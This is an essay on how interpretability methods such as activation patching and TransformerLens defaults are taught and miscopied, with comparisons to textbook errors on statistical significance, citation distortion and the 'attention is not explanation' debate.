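The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can recognise a friend's face but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge.

In 1974, the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. No laboratory succeeded by using written descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Collins argued that these people couldn't have written down every detail that mattered, partly because they didn't know which details mattered.

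Interpretability should be easier to learn from written sources, because a student can run the same code on the same model. But code shows which settings someone chose, not necessarily why. Causal tracing, for example, needs enough noise to stop the model from answering correctly. Zhang and Nanda found that with slightly less noise than the ROME study used, the model could still answer correctly. A student who knows only to "add noise to the subject" could therefore add too little and get a corrupted run that still produces the right answer.

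ARENA in 12 weeks passes on the practical lesson that most bugs in patching code are swapped variables. If a student mistakenly patches clean activations into a run on the clean prompt, nothing changes and every component appears to have 100% recovery. If the student swaps both the prompt and the saved activations, the experiment becomes noising, and the results may look plausible enough to report as denoising. An experienced mentor would probably spot the first mistake immediately, but the second is harder to see from a chart.

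A researcher who reviewed *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, a retrospective on the IOI study, similarly concluded that causal interventions can be powerful if researchers perform them appropriately, but that this is hard to do.

Some mentors have tried to write this knowledge down. During the winter 2022 round of MATS, Stefan Heimersheim (username StefanHex) wrote a tutorial that explains his thinking as well as the code. Heimersheim and Nanda's guide to patching also began as advice for a small group, the MATS scholars, who received an earlier version titled "Everything Activation Patching" in July 2023. The public version followed in 2024, and until then a newcomer outside the programme would have needed to know someone with a copy.

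Once the guide was public, anyone could ask questions about it. One reader of the web version had assumed that if patching a set of components restores the behaviour, the set must contain the whole circuit. The reply gave the two-chain counterexample described earlier. Another reader asked whether to denoise two paths together or separately. These are easy misunderstandings, and the scholars who read the private version may have had them too. But the answers are in the comments, so people who download the guide as a PDF won't see them.

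### Heimersheim's list of folk wisdom

Heimersheim later wrote *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers*, mostly for mentees, and introduced it as "folk wisdom & recent results". He warned that he had written it quickly and might have misrepresented some things.

The list originally confused local and distributed codes. In a local code, each concept has its own neuron, while in a distributed code, each concept is a pattern across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Superposition is the idea that a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting these patterns overlap slightly. It requires a distributed code, so a mentee who learned the terms from the original list would have had the idea backwards.

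A reader pointed out the mistake, and Heimersheim agreed that he had "totally mixed up" the terms. He removed them instead of swapping them, so later readers won't find the correct definitions in the list. Anyone who had already taken notes would have to revisit the page to learn of the change.

Another reader asked where to find the arguments for CLDR (cross-layer distributed representation), an acronym on the list. Heimersheim replied that a colleague hadn't written them up anywhere yet, and removed the acronym. A third asked who "we" referred to in phrases like "we think". Heimersheim answered that most researchers in the field more or less agree with the list, but that it is biased towards the people he talks to. That bias makes it hard to tell whether a belief on the list is widespread or just common among his colleagues.

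At least one inference that remains on the list is too strong. Models can learn to work without layer normalisation, the rescaling step described earlier, but that doesn't show that the step does nothing substantial in models that have it. In the models that Rushing and Nanda studied, for example, normalisation contributed to self-repair.

Because the list was published, readers who knew better could correct its mistake. A mentor who made the same mistake in conversation might never have been corrected.

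### Choices built into software

Students can learn a practice from a library's defaults, and those who never change a setting may not know there was a choice. The table compares how the notebook, its descendant and the library's newest loader handle three such choices.

| Choice | TransformerLens notebook | arena-in-12-weeks, September 2026 | New loader in TransformerLens 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a start token when analysing a prompt | Requested in the code | Left to the default, which adds it | Added by default |
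| Fold normalisation weights into the next layer | Requested in the code | Left to the default, which folds them | Off unless the user asks for it |
| Centre the weights | Requested in the code | Left to the default, which centres them | Off unless the user asks for it |

In the notebook, Nanda chose all three explicitly. The companion site's code has the same effect, but the choices are no longer visible.

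#### The start token

By default, TransformerLens adds a special token to the start of a prompt. GPT-2 wasn't trained with this token, but Nanda finds that it often makes the model's behaviour more stable. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the new loader keeps this default because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting place. A head's attention weights have to add up to one, so they must go somewhere even when the head has nothing to do.

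The start token moves every word along by one position. In "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the second "John" is at position 10 with the start token, counting from zero, and 9 without it. A student who patches position 10 without the start token will patch "gave" instead. According to TransformerLens, position errors of this kind usually come from the start-token setting.

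When generating text, but not when analysing it, the new loader also ignores the user's start-token setting and follows the model's own convention. A student could therefore watch the model complete a sentence without the start token and then analyse the same sentence with it.

#### Folded and centred weights

After the final rescaling, the model multiplies each entry of the residual stream by a learned weight. Folding moves these weights into the matrix that converts the stream to logits. The output stays the same, but direct logit attribution becomes simpler because the code no longer has to apply the weights separately.

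Suppose the stream has only two entries, with learned weights of 2 and 0.5, and the logit difference is the sum of the two weighted entries. Component A writes 3 to the first entry and component B writes 3 to the second. Ignoring the scale and mean subtraction, A contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and B contributes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a student runs code written for folded weights on an unfolded model, the code omits the learned weights and gives both components a score of 3.

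Centring the final matrix is less risky for this analysis because it shifts all the logits at a given position by the same amount, so the logit difference and the probabilities don't change.

The old loader folded and centred the weights by default. The new one, TransformerBridge, leaves them as the model's developers published them, which TransformerLens calls "the biggest behavioral change" in version 3. Larson (2026), who had become the main maintainer in February, announced the release in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April and explained that the old design required someone to reimplement every new type of model inside the library. The new loader works with the original implementations and supported 48 types at launch.

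The old loader still works in version 3, so existing courses that use it, such as the September page from arena-in-12-weeks, don't break immediately. But Larson intends to remove the loader in the next major version, so course authors will eventually have to update their code. Anyone who replaces only the loading line will get unfolded weights, and the attribution code may still run and produce a reasonable-looking chart. Users who follow the migration guide will also switch on compatibility mode, which restores the old processing.

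#### The direction and the metric

The general patching function in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.patching* takes inputs named "corrupted tokens" and "clean cache", so a student who follows the names will denoise. To run noising, the student has to pass the clean prompt as the corrupted tokens and the corrupted activations as the clean cache. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* shows the same input names in a copy from May 2026, after version 3 came out.

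Students who follow the names run a test of sufficiency without having to choose it. This probably makes denoising more common in student projects, but that is an inference. The function has no built-in metric, so students at least have to decide what to measure.

Other tools differ in how much they leave students to decide. The guide to one patching library, *Causal patching*, calls a component with a high effect "important" and says that one with an effect near zero doesn't contribute to the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. Its example uses denoising, which would give both inputs of an AND gate an effect of zero even though the difference depends on them. Users of nnsight write each intervention themselves in ordinary Python. A beginner therefore has to choose the patching direction and the metric, and example code is the obvious place to look.

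### Compression into slogans and table cells

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* has a table that tells users when to fold and centre the weights. The table says to do this for direct logit attribution because raw weights "produce different (wrong) attributions". This is true of code that expects folded weights, but the table leaves out that condition. Attribution works equally well on raw weights if the code applies the learned normalisation weights itself. A student who learns the rule from the table could wrongly conclude that the method is invalid on an unprocessed model.

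The same page explains elsewhere that folding is mathematically equivalent, but the table gives folding as the reason the logits won't match the original model's. Centring the final matrix is a better explanation, because it shifts the logits.

The IOI paper's tests lost more when others shortened them. Besides faithfulness (how well the circuit works alone) and completeness (the harder test that removes heads), Wang and colleagues tested minimality. A circuit is minimal if every head in it makes a difference once researchers remove some suitable set of other heads.

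Northeastern's page on the circuit uses "necessity" and "sufficiency" as headings for these tests. "Sufficiency" describes faithfulness fairly well, but "necessity" is a poor summary of minimality. A backup name mover can pass the minimality test because it matters once the main name movers are gone, but removing it from a normal run does little, so it isn't necessary by the damage score used earlier. Students who know only the headings could easily conclude that the model needs each of the 26 heads, which is the mistake in Tsugrii's chapter.

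Li's course slides, *The Causal Approach to Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a circuit as "the path that a signal takes" through the model. The IOI circuit has several parallel paths that combine, so a student who pictured a single path might stop looking after finding one. Li credits Atticus Geiger, Jack Merullo and McDougall for the slides he adapted. McDougall also wrote the ARENA exercises, so this is another route from his teaching materials into a course. Li could have taken the definition from the earlier slides or written it himself.

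Compression doesn't always cause trouble. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp* explains induction heads with three labels, "Route", "Match" and "Copy", but follows each with a sentence about what the heads do. It also tells students to distinguish between evidence from activations and evidence from analysing the weights.

### Copying without the surrounding text

Copying preserves the exact words or code but often loses the reasons for them. On the companion site, for example, someone kept a function that depends on prompts of equal length but explained in the padding comment, in a new way, why it works. The shared code is documented, but nobody has recorded how the comment came about.

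Examples can spread in the same way. Orchestra Research publishes instructions for AI coding agents. Its patching recipe, *nnsight*, pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in" with a corrupted prompt about the Colosseum. TransformerLens uses the same pair to explain its patching functions, and Nanda's glossary uses it too. Whoever wrote the recipe may have copied the pair from either source, or a language model trained on it may have suggested it.

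Demonstrating patching with a familiar pair of landmarks is convenient because students can compare their results, but it concentrates attention on a few prompts. If many courses use the same pair, their agreement is little evidence that the result holds for other facts.

### Versions that drift apart

Even the official documentation for one library can contradict itself. The migration guide for TransformerLens 3 says that the new loader has no options for setting the context length or splitting a model across several processors, but the loader's reference page lists both. The developers probably added the options after writing the guide, since Larson's announcement had described loading models across several processors as planned work.

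Inconsistent definitions can also survive within a single project's pages. The front page of graphpatch, another patching library, gives "ablation" as a common name for activation patching. The project's page *What is activation patching?* separates the terms, using "activation patching" for values taken from a run under other conditions and "ablation" for more constant values, such as zeros or averages. The second page is more useful to a beginner because it explains the difference and presents it as the author's impression of how people use the words.

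Readers can also create new versions. One reader of Heimersheim's tutorial changed the notebook to stop it running out of memory and posted a link to the new copy. Any mistake found in the explanation would then need correcting in both notebooks.

The differences between versions are documented, but their effect on what students believe is an inference. This evidence doesn't show how often students learn something false from an outdated page.

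### Two research communities and their vocabularies

Some inconsistencies arose because researchers with different backgrounds studied the same models. One group came from natural language processing (NLP), which had long studied what language models represent. Another formed around AI safety and called its work "mechanistic interpretability". In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe examine how "mechanistic" came to have several meanings.

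Li's slides summarise four meanings of "mechanistic". The narrow technical meaning is understanding neural networks through their causal mechanisms, and the broad technical meaning is any research that describes a model's internals. The narrow cultural meaning refers to AI safety researchers with philosophical motives, and the broad cultural meaning refers to AI researchers interested in model internals. A linear probe is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense, because a probe alone doesn't test a cause. Two people could therefore agree about an experiment but disagree about whether a "mechanistic" result needs an intervention.

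The same slides show how the vocabularies have merged. The heading "Causal Mediation via Activation Patching" appears above diagrams from a 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues. Another heading describes causal tracing as "Mediation with Ablations", although the procedure adds noise to the input and then restores clean activations. A student could reasonably infer that mediation, patching, tracing and ablation are all names for one method.

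"Indirect effect" is a more serious problem because the two traditions can use it for different numbers. In mediation analysis, the change of prompt is the cause, and the indirect effect is the part of its effect that passes through the component. Researchers who trace circuits often treat the component as the cause, so for them the indirect effect is only what it causes through later components.

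Suppose patching in a head's corrupted value has the same effect as deleting the head did in the earlier backup-heads example, lowering the logit difference by 0.6 overall. In mediation terms, the head's indirect effect is 0.6. In circuit terms, 0.6 is the total effect, and the indirect effect is −1.4 because the later heads offset part of the direct effect. A student who read in one text that the indirect effect was small and positive, and in another that it was large and negative, might think one of them was wrong.

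The different uses of these terms are documented, but it is less certain that the merging of the communities caused any particular error in a teaching text. A writer who knew only one vocabulary could make the same mistake.

### AI-written explanations

Mentors now encourage newcomers to use language models heavily while learning interpretability, because the models can supply background that beginners lack. Each time a student asks a model to explain a paper, it generates a new summary, and there is usually no public page where other readers could correct it.

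In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the original texts. They looked for summaries with broader conclusions than the original, for example because the summary turned a finding about the people in a study into a claim about people in general, or changed a result from the past tense to the present.

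Most of the models overgeneralised, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

The same kind of change would be particularly damaging to patching results. "Restoring this head recovered the preference for 'Mary' on these prompts" could become "This head identifies the indirect object." The second sentence leaves out the direction of the patch, the metric and the prompts, and sounds like a general fact about the head. But Peters and Chin-Yee tested older models, and on science and medicine, not interpretability. Their results show that summaries can introduce this error, but not how often current models make it when they explain patching.

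AI agents may also read teaching material on a student's behalf. Smithery's *transformer lens interpretability* is a set of instructions that an agent can load before using the library, with mistakes marked "WRONG" and corrections marked "RIGHT". One pair is right that layer normalisation shouldn't be ignored when calculating an MLP layer's input, but the corrected code also looks up a learned normalisation weight and then doesn't use it. When the old loader folds the weights, that separate weight no longer exists, so the line would probably cause an error.

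In this case the error would at least alert the student. If an agent instead chose denoising because its instructions contained only a denoising example, the code would run normally, and the student might see the finished chart without learning that there was a choice of direction.

Larson is also developing a tool that uses Claude to draft the code connecting new models to TransformerLens. The library's tests compare each connected model's outputs with the original's, so they should catch many mistakes in the generated code. An explanation of what a patch proves has no equivalent test, because a wrong interpretation doesn't change the model's output.

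## Evidence from other sciences on errors in textbooks and citations

Nobody appears to have counted how often interpretability teaching materials get a method wrong. The closest evidence comes from audits of research papers. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten interpretability papers for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measurement supports a causal claim. For activation patching, one such condition is that the patch doesn't activate a route that the model normally leaves unused. None of the ten papers had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the claim's assumptions.

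Two other people then coded 30 papers and again recorded no section on assumptions. But they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely show such a section, and they agreed on how much a paper disclosed in only 57% of cases. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and warn that their counts don't estimate how common the problem is. They also say the IOI researchers patched 10 attention heads, although the circuit has 26.

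Psychology has better evidence on teaching, because almost every student learns about statistical significance, and researchers can compare what people say about it with an agreed definition.

### What psychology students learn about significance

The p-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) is true. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. A typical false definition is that a significant result has less than a 5% chance of being due to chance.

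*The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) uses an HIV test to show that a p-value can differ greatly from the probability that a result is a fluke. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the virus, and the test is positive for 99.9% of infected people and 0.01% of uninfected people. Testing 10,000 people will produce about one true positive and one false positive. If the null hypothesis is that a person is uninfected, a positive result has a p-value of 0.0001. Someone who falsely defines the p-value as the probability of a fluke would put that probability at 0.01%, but it is about 50%.

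In *Misinterpretations of Significance*, Haller and Krauss (2002) tested this understanding at six German universities. They described an experiment that compared a treatment group with a control group and gave p = 0.01, then asked people to mark six statements true or false. All six are false, and they told participants that several or none might be correct. Oakes had put the same statements to British academic psychologists in 1986, and the last column gives their answers.

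| False statement | Students (44) | Lecturers and professors not teaching statistics (39) | Statistics teachers (30) | British academics, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The null hypothesis is definitely false | 34% | 15% | 10% | 1% |
| 2. You know the probability that the null hypothesis is true | 32% | 26% | 17% | 36% |
| 3. The experimental hypothesis is definitely true | 20% | 13% | 10% | 6% |
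| 4. You can work out the probability that the experimental hypothesis is true | 59% | 33% | 33% | 66% |
| 5. You know the probability that rejecting the null hypothesis is a mistake | 68% | 67% | 73% | 86% |
| 6. Repeating the experiment many times would give a significant result 99% of the time | 41% | 49% | 37% | 60% |

Every student accepted at least one false statement, although all had passed a statistics course that covered significance tests. So did 90% of the lecturers and professors who didn't teach statistics and 80% of the statistics teachers. (The question has an error of its own. As Gigerenzer and colleagues print it, the test has 18 degrees of freedom, but two groups of 20 people give 38. This doesn't affect the answers.)

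Responses to the fifth statement may exaggerate the problem a little. If the null hypothesis is true, a test at the 1% level will wrongly reject it 1% of the time, and a hurried reader could assume the statement included that condition. But a third of the statistics teachers also accepted the fourth statement, which is harder to excuse.

These figures don't show that the students learned the errors from their teachers. They could have heard the correct definition and forgotten it. Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues (2019), in *Failing Grade*, raised this possibility and examined what textbooks tell students in the first place. They collected 30 introductory psychology textbooks, including the bestsellers in the United States and Canada in 2017–18. Three of the researchers independently coded each book's most prominent definition and its explanation, then met to resolve disagreements. They used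 seven known fallacies and a category for anything else:

| Fallacy | What significance supposedly means | Definitions (of 25) | Explanations (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds against chance | Less than a 5% chance that the result is due to chance | 20 | 24 |
| Local Type I error | Less than a 5% chance that a false positive has occurred | 0 | 0 |
| Inverse probability | Less than a 5% chance that the null hypothesis is true | 0 | 2 |
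| Replicability | More than a 95% chance that a repeat would be significant | 0 | 0 |
| Validity | More than a 95% chance that the alternative hypothesis is true | 1 | 0 |
| Meaningfulness | The result confirms the research hypothesis | 1 | 10 |
| Quality | The study was a good one | 0 | 0 |
| Other | An error outside these categories | 1 | 1 |

Of the 28 books that defined or explained significance, 25 (89%) contained at least one fallacy. The other two books in the sample neither defined nor explained it, so the share across all 30 is 83%.

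Most of this total depends on the phrase "due to chance". *Failing grade, or a C+?* (2019), a blog post, tentatively defends the "odds against chance" wording. A lenient marker might read "due to chance" as loose shorthand for "would happen by chance alone". Even then, at least ten of the 28 books (36%) would be wrong, because their explanations contain the meaningfulness fallacy.

The errors found in the two studies also don't fully match. The German statistics teachers most often accepted the statement about mistaken rejection, and more than a third accepted the one about repeating the experiment, but none of the textbooks contained either error. The samples come from different countries and decades, so the teachers may have used other books. They may also have reached the errors on their own, since someone who believes that a result has a 1% chance of being a fluke can easily conclude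 that rejecting the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being a mistake.

Cassidy and colleagues give two possible reasons why so many books share one fallacy. Their authors may have drawn on similar sources, or the fallacy may be especially tempting to anyone simplifying the idea for beginners. Gigerenzer and colleagues found related errors in some of the first textbooks to teach significance tests to psychologists. One of these, Guilford's 1942 textbook, alternated between correct, incorrect and ambiguous statements. Williams (1999) reports that Gigerenzer counted nine interpretations of the significance level in a single textbook. In vision science, Strasburger (2020), in *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*, writes that textbook authors copy from other textbooks and that lecturers take most of their material from textbooks, though he offers this as common experience, not measurement.

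### How citations can turn a hypothesis into a fact

Textbook authors seldom cite a source for each sentence, so it is hard to trace how an error got into a textbook. Errors are easier to trace through research papers. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief is that patients' muscle fibres produce, and are injured by, β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the belief and the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

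Ten of the papers contained most of the relevant data from patients. Four supported the belief, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. The researchers found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, when a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers still received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so hostility to rival researchers doesn't explain the pattern.

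Review articles magnified the imbalance. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of references that link one paper to another. He found 220,553 paths supporting the belief by 2007 and 28 opposing it. Four reviews by one research group, none of which reported new data, lay on 95% of the supportive paths. When Greenberg simulated a network in which authors who cited supportive work also cited critical work of the same kind and date, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

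Some claims also grew more certain as authors repeated them. One paper proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. In total, 27 papers made a version of this claim, and nine of the 37 citations supporting it led to papers that didn't address timing. Greenberg also obtained nine funded grant proposals that discussed the belief and found selective or unsupported citation in eight.

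Greenberg didn't test the belief itself, so the study doesn't show that it is false. A colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data, but deciding whether a sentence supports a claim still takes judgement. The study also covers only one belief, so it can't show how often this happens.

Researchers have found similar citation patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network built from 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs. An article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced an estimate of how much of the world lichens cover to a 1987 publication that was not peer-reviewed and gave no evidence for it. They found the figure in 76 academic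 articles, sometimes with the number or context changed. Researchers choose cases like these because something has gone wrong, so the cases show how errors spread but not how common they are.

*Re-evaluating evidence for giant genomes in amoebae* reports that exaggerated genome sizes reached educational and popular books, where their spread is much harder to trace because indexes cover such books poorly and many exist only in local languages.

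### A correction that became folklore

Many people have heard that spinach became famous for its iron because a nineteenth-century scientist misplaced a decimal point, making the iron content look ten times too high. The best-known version comes from *Fake!* (Hamblin, 1981), a *British Medical Journal* article on scientific fraud. Hamblin wrote that German chemists discovered the mistake in the 1930s, but he gave no reference, names or exact dates.

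Rekdal (2014), in *Academic urban legends*, traced the story back and found no evidence that anyone had made the decimal error. Before Hamblin, the nutritionist Arnold Bender had written only that a misplaced decimal point "appears to have been" the cause. Rekdal thinks that Hamblin heard some version of this and accidentally stated it as fact, and that the journal then gave it credibility. Later authors copied the story from one another without saying so, so their versions looked like independent confirmations, though the German scientists' names change from one version to the next, according to the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2014).

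The debunking of the decimal story also needed correction. The criminologist Mike Sutton first concluded that Hamblin had invented the story, but changed his mind after finding Bender's earlier versions. Mielewczik and Moll (2016), in *Spinach in Blunderland*, point out that Sutton's original search missed many German and French sources. They found an 1846 analysis of spinach's iron content and an 1852 encyclopaedia entry that called it rich in iron, about 40 years before the discovery that Hamblin described. When asked for his source 29 years after the article, Hamblin couldn't remember it and acknowledged the oversight.

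The correction was right that spinach has little more iron than other leafy greens, but wrong about how the mistaken belief arose. "Attribution is correlational" likewise corrects a real mistake but gives a false reason. People have little motive to check such corrections, because their advice is sound and repeating them makes people look careful.

### Which premises hold for interpretability

Inferring from these cases that interpretability courses spread errors in the same way requires several premises, some better supported than others.

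One premise is that teachers share their students' misconceptions. Haller and Krauss tested this for statistical significance, but nobody has given interpretability teachers a similar test, so for now the premise is only plausible in their case. Slips in expert guides are weak evidence for it, because an author who writes "denoising" instead of "noising" in an otherwise correct explanation has probably made a typing error.

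False statements clearly get into interpretability teaching texts, since Tsugrii's patching chapter connects denoising with necessity several times. But the 89% figure doesn't apply to these texts. Cassidy and colleagues could collect the leading books in an established market and check them against a settled definition. Anyone who tried this with interpretability tutorials would first have to decide which texts count, and what "patching" and "necessary" mean in each.

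Copying between texts is better documented in interpretability than in psychology. Cassidy and colleagues could only infer a common source from similar errors, whereas McDougall has described building exercises from Nanda's notebook. This shows that code and examples were copied, but not that a false rule was copied with them. Several writers could independently arrive at "correlation, not causation" because the warning is so familiar.

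Claims may also lose their qualifications in new texts, whether or not AI-written summaries contribute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length text from October, describes patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims" and attain "rigorous causal proof", which is stronger than Heimersheim and Nanda's account. This resembles the hardening that Greenberg found, but the wording has no citation, so readers cannot tell whether it is a strengthened version of someone else's claim or an original one.

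Psychologists have published warnings about significance tests since at least 1960, and most textbooks still got them wrong almost 60 years later. The interpretability texts are only a few years old, so we can't yet tell whether their errors will last as long. Their authors can also edit a web page within hours, as Heimersheim did with his list, while a textbook author has to wait for a new edition. This advantage is limited because edits don't reach copies or readers' notes.

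A more interesting difference is that interpretability students can test claims by running code. A student who reads that a head is necessary can noise it and see whether the behaviour breaks, which is far easier than repeating the muscle biopsies in Greenberg's network. But students can also simulate significance tests on a laptop, by generating thousands of experiments with no real effect and counting how many reach p < 0.05. The false definitions are still in textbooks. Code exposes an error only if someone runs the experiment that would contradict it, and a student who believes that denoising tests necessity has no reason to run noising as well. Experiments also cannot settle whether "correlational" is the right word for a calculation.

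Interpretability also has fewer people to write and review its teaching texts. Nanda wrote or co-wrote several of the main ones, so his mistakes and his corrections could both reach a large share of newcomers. More reviewers would help only if they knew the correct rule. Psychology has many more potential reviewers, but 25 of 28 psychology textbooks still got statistical significance wrong.

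## Interpretability rules that were tested and revised

Interpretability researchers have tested several of their field's rules, including ones about attention weights, the storage of facts, in-context learning and patched directions. In these four cases, the experiments narrowed the rule instead of simply refuting it, and teaching texts only partly reflect these revisions.

### Attention weights as explanations

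Before transformers became standard, many text classifiers used a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes a text forwards and backwards and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention layer gave each hidden state a weight, and the classifier based its prediction on the weighted average. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap over the words. If "waste" was the brightest word in a negative film review, it was natural to conclude that the word had caused the model's prediction.

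The rule that attention shows which words mattered seems to have started as an assumption rather than as one carefully hedged finding. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace wrote that researchers often only implied it, though a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues had called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace knew of no formal test of the assumption, and noted that one of them had himself presented attention as a source of interpretability.

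"Attention is not Explanation" argues that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction.

"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words in each text by attention and compared this ranking with others based on gradients and on leaving out one word at a time. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 in an LSTM and about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. In telling hockey posts from baseball posts, the LSTM's average was only about 0.1, while the simpler network's was again about 0.65.

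Jain and Wallace suspected that the difference came from the hidden states. In an LSTM, the state at "waste" can contain information from the whole review, so a large weight on that state isn't necessarily a large weight on the word itself.

To test whether the attention weights affected the prediction, Jain and Wallace shuffled them 100 times for each text. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but barely changed the output. In one negative review, the model had attended to "waste". They found weights that focused on "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Shuffling the weights in that review typically changed the output by only 0.006.

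Two very different attention heatmaps can give almost the same prediction. Suppose each hidden state in a three-word review already summarises the whole review, and the three states would give sentiment scores of −2.0, −2.1 and −1.9 on their own. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a weighted average of −2.00, which a standard logistic function converts to an 11.9% probability that the review is positive. Moving the weight of 0.8 to the last word changes the average to −1.93 and the probability to 12.7%.

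One exception was the task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, where a few words were strong evidence of the disease and moving attention away from them often changed a positive prediction. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that they had mostly tested recurrent networks such as LSTMs, that irrelevant words might have lowered the agreement scores, and that a prediction could have several good explanations. Their abstract was blunter, concluding that standard attention modules don't provide meaningful explanations and "should not be treated as though they do".

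### "Attention is not not Explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the ranking results convincing but objected to the replacement weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce the misleading heatmaps. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be one explanation among several.

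They first checked whether the models needed attention. When they made the attention weights equal, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false positives against missed cases) fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes records. Changing the weights in the news model is therefore a poor test of attention as an explanation, because the model hardly benefits from attention.

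In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention weights normally vary. The weights stayed surprisingly similar for short sentiment examples. For records without diabetes, the weights already varied so much between runs that it was less remarkable to find replacement weights that gave nearly the same predictions.

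Wiegreffe and Pinter's strongest test addressed their own objection to Jain and Wallace by training new models to make the same predictions as the originals while attending to different words. On IMDB, one new model had an F1 score of 0.905, against the original's 0.902, although their attention weights differed by 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.693. Properly trained models can therefore give very different heatmaps for nearly the same predictions, which supports Jain and Wallace more than the reply's title, "Attention is not not Explanation", suggests. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that this should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

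However, the new models' weights were less useful elsewhere. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave several sets of weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context, and measured its F1 score:

| Weights supplied to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short sentiment texts | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
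| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On IMDB, the simple network did worse with the altered weights than with equal ones, but better with the LSTM's original weights than with those it learned itself. The original weights therefore pick out words useful for the task. But the test doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words in the same way, since a good list of sentiment words from any source would help the simple network.

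Much of the remaining dispute was about what "explanation" meant. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one describes how the model reached its prediction. Jain and Wallace were asking about faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that finding a second set of attention weights doesn't make the first one implausible, and that researchers should say which kind of explanation they want.

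### How the correction became a slogan

"Attention is not Explanation" was easy to remember and repeat. A class presentation from the University of Cambridge lists later papers with similar titles, including *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022). The survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) gives a less memorable answer, that it depends on the task. For example, attention heads in transformers often follow grammatical relations, so they can help explain how a model handles syntax in general. But one study found that when an LSTM classifies a single text, attention acts more like a gate that lets information through, and concluded that its weights don't explain the model's reasoning.

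The short version continued to spread in expert texts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that studying attention patterns "can often be misleading". They cite Jain and Wallace for this, but not Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply. The passage is about attention heads in transformers, while Jain and Wallace mainly tested a single attention layer on top of an LSTM, a different type of network. The other paper cited there, by Pruthi and colleagues, supports the claim better because they also tested BERT, which is a transformer.

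Seminar slides from Imperial College London (2026) appear to group attention patterns with probes as ways to observe correlations in a model. This repeats the mistake in "attribution is correlational". An attention weight isn't a correlation, because the head uses it to compute its output. However, the head multiplies each weight by the information it takes from that weight's position, and an attention heatmap shows only the weights.

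Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on "the" and 0.1 on "Mary". Suppose also that, at full weight, the information at "the" would add 0.1 to the logit difference and the information at "Mary" would add 3.0. The head then adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from "the" and 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.30 from "Mary". In the heatmap, "the" would look most important, although "Mary" contributed more than three times as much.

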